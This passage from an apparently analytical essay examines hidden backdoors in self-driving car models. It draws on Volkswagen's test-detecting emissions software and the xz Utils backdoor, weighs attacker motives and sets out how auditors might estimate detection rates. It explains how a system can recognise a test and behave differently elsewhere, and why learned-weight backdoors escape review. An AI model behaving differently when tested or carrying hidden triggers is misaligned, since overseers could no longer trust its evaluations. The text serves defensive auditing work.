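For years, Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently in official tests and on the road. Starting with model year 2009, its US diesel cars contained engine software that recognised an emissions test from signals such as speed, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel. Nobody needs to steer in a laboratory test because the car runs on rollers. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

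Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, after regulators had pressed it for an explanation for more than a year.

As with a backdoor, the software detected a condition and changed the car's behaviour, so passing the official test revealed little about what the car did elsewhere. Predictable tests are still a weakness. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, announces its test procedures in advance. A manufacturer could tune a system to react to standard test dummies but not to real pedestrians in varied clothing. Newer EU rules for automated driving set requirements for a wide range of conditions without limiting which tests can be used,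 and authorities can retest cars already on the market.

Volkswagen's software was easier to expose than a backdoor would be, because the cars polluted too much in ordinary driving. Anyone who measured the exhaust on the road could find the problem without knowing how the software recognised a test. Road tests would miss a backdoor unless the trigger appeared. Volkswagen's method was also written in program code, which specialists later found and read. They could not read a rule stored in a model's learned weights the same way.

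The Volkswagen case also shows that the manufacturer itself can be responsible. A manufacturer already has access to the data, training code and weights, so security measures against outsiders would not stop it.

### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and many computers running the Linux operating system use it. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of the people in charge of it. That person then added a conventional software backdoor to two versions released in February and March 2024. On some systems, the holder of a secret key could have used it to run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

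Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, discovered the backdoor by chance in March 2024. While testing database software, he noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than usual. By then, the altered versions had reached mainly test and early-release editions of Linux. Without his discovery, they might have spread to far more computers.

The attacker had hidden much of the xz backdoor in files that looked like test data. Reviewers couldn't easily see what these files did, just as openpilot's reviewers can't read a new file of weights. But the backdoor slowed the computer down because it added instructions that ran at each login. A backdoor in learned weights wouldn't necessarily slow it down, since a network with a fixed design usually performs the same number of calculations whatever its weights are.

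The xz Utils case shows that at least one attacker was willing to spend years gaining the access needed for a hidden attack, which is a reason not to set *p* very low. Its lucky discovery suggests that similar attacks could remain hidden, which is a reason to set *q* high. Many people outside the project could examine xz Utils, but most driving models have no such outside scrutiny, so a lucky discovery is probably less likely in a car.

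### Why attackers might choose something else

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign, which also works on human drivers. An attacker who wants to fool only the car's software can try an adversarial sticker, which requires no access to the training data. Conventional hacking can work from much farther away. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile network to cut a Jeep's power on a motorway, and the manufacturer later recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

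A backdoor requires more preparation, and the result is less certain. After getting one into a car, the attacker needs it to survive every update until the attack. An attacker without access to the current weights may be able to check that it still works only by showing the trigger to a real car. AI agents have made some backdoors easy to build, as Dabholkar and colleagues found, but the attacker still needs access.

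A government might accept these difficulties if it wanted a hidden capability in another country's cars that would be hard to trace. But if it controlled a supplier with remote access, it could disable thousands of cars at once with a conventional command, while agents placing trigger stickers would have to prepare one junction at a time. An angry employee might already have the necessary access, but could do damage more quickly by deleting data or breaking the training code.

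These are good reasons to set *p* low, but they do not lower *q*. They may even raise it, because an intelligence service willing to go to this much trouble would probably keep the backdoor unused until it was needed.

### Claims that no evidence can count against

A sceptic could say that warnings about hidden backdoors are worthless if no observation would count against them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes this problem throughout computer security. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation proves that it is secure. Similarly, events can confirm a prediction that has no time limit but never refute it. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and someone could still insist that an attacker will eventually guess it. The claim that a backdoor will one day cause a crash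 has the same defect.

Herley is also concerned that such claims leave people with a growing list of security advice and no systematic way to rank it. A newly discovered attack can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can show that a safeguard is unnecessary. For example, suppose someone claims that a car can't be secure unless its maker scans the weights for backdoors. To refute this, a critic would have to observe that an unscanned car is secure, which is impossible. By contrast, a single missed backdoor would refute the claim that scanning is enough. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends using counterexamples of this kind to refine security claims, much as scientists revise a theory after a failed prediction.

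The objection defeats the open-ended warning, but not a claim about particular models at a particular time. An example is the claim that at least one driving model in use at the end of 2026 contains a planted backdoor. Several findings would make this more likely:

- An auditor finds a small trigger that works on a production model but not on a clean copy, and the training archive contains altered examples with the same trigger.
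- Cars with the same software version crash at several places where someone has put the same unusual object.
- A manufacturer discovers that someone has tampered with its training code or data for a driving model.

Other findings would make it less likely:

- Independent auditors examine the weights of many production models and find no backdoor.
- Investigators routinely run crash footage through the model that was in the car, and find other explanations for its mistakes.
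- Security testers repeatedly try to get poisoned examples past manufacturers' checks, and fail.

Suppose the estimated probability that a model is backdoored is 4%, and an auditor's detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the estimate falls to about 0.5%. If it does, the estimate rises to about 27%, which would justify a closer look at the training data but would not prove an attack.

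The calculation is only as reliable as the estimates of the detector's error rates on driving models. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. Such a team could measure the error rates by planting harmless backdoors in some copies of a production model and asking auditors to find them without telling them which copies are clean. It could also give crash investigators data from simulated crashes, some caused by a planted trigger, and count how many of those they recognise. A manufacturer could then use these measurements to estimate *q*, at least for the kinds of backdoor the team had tried.
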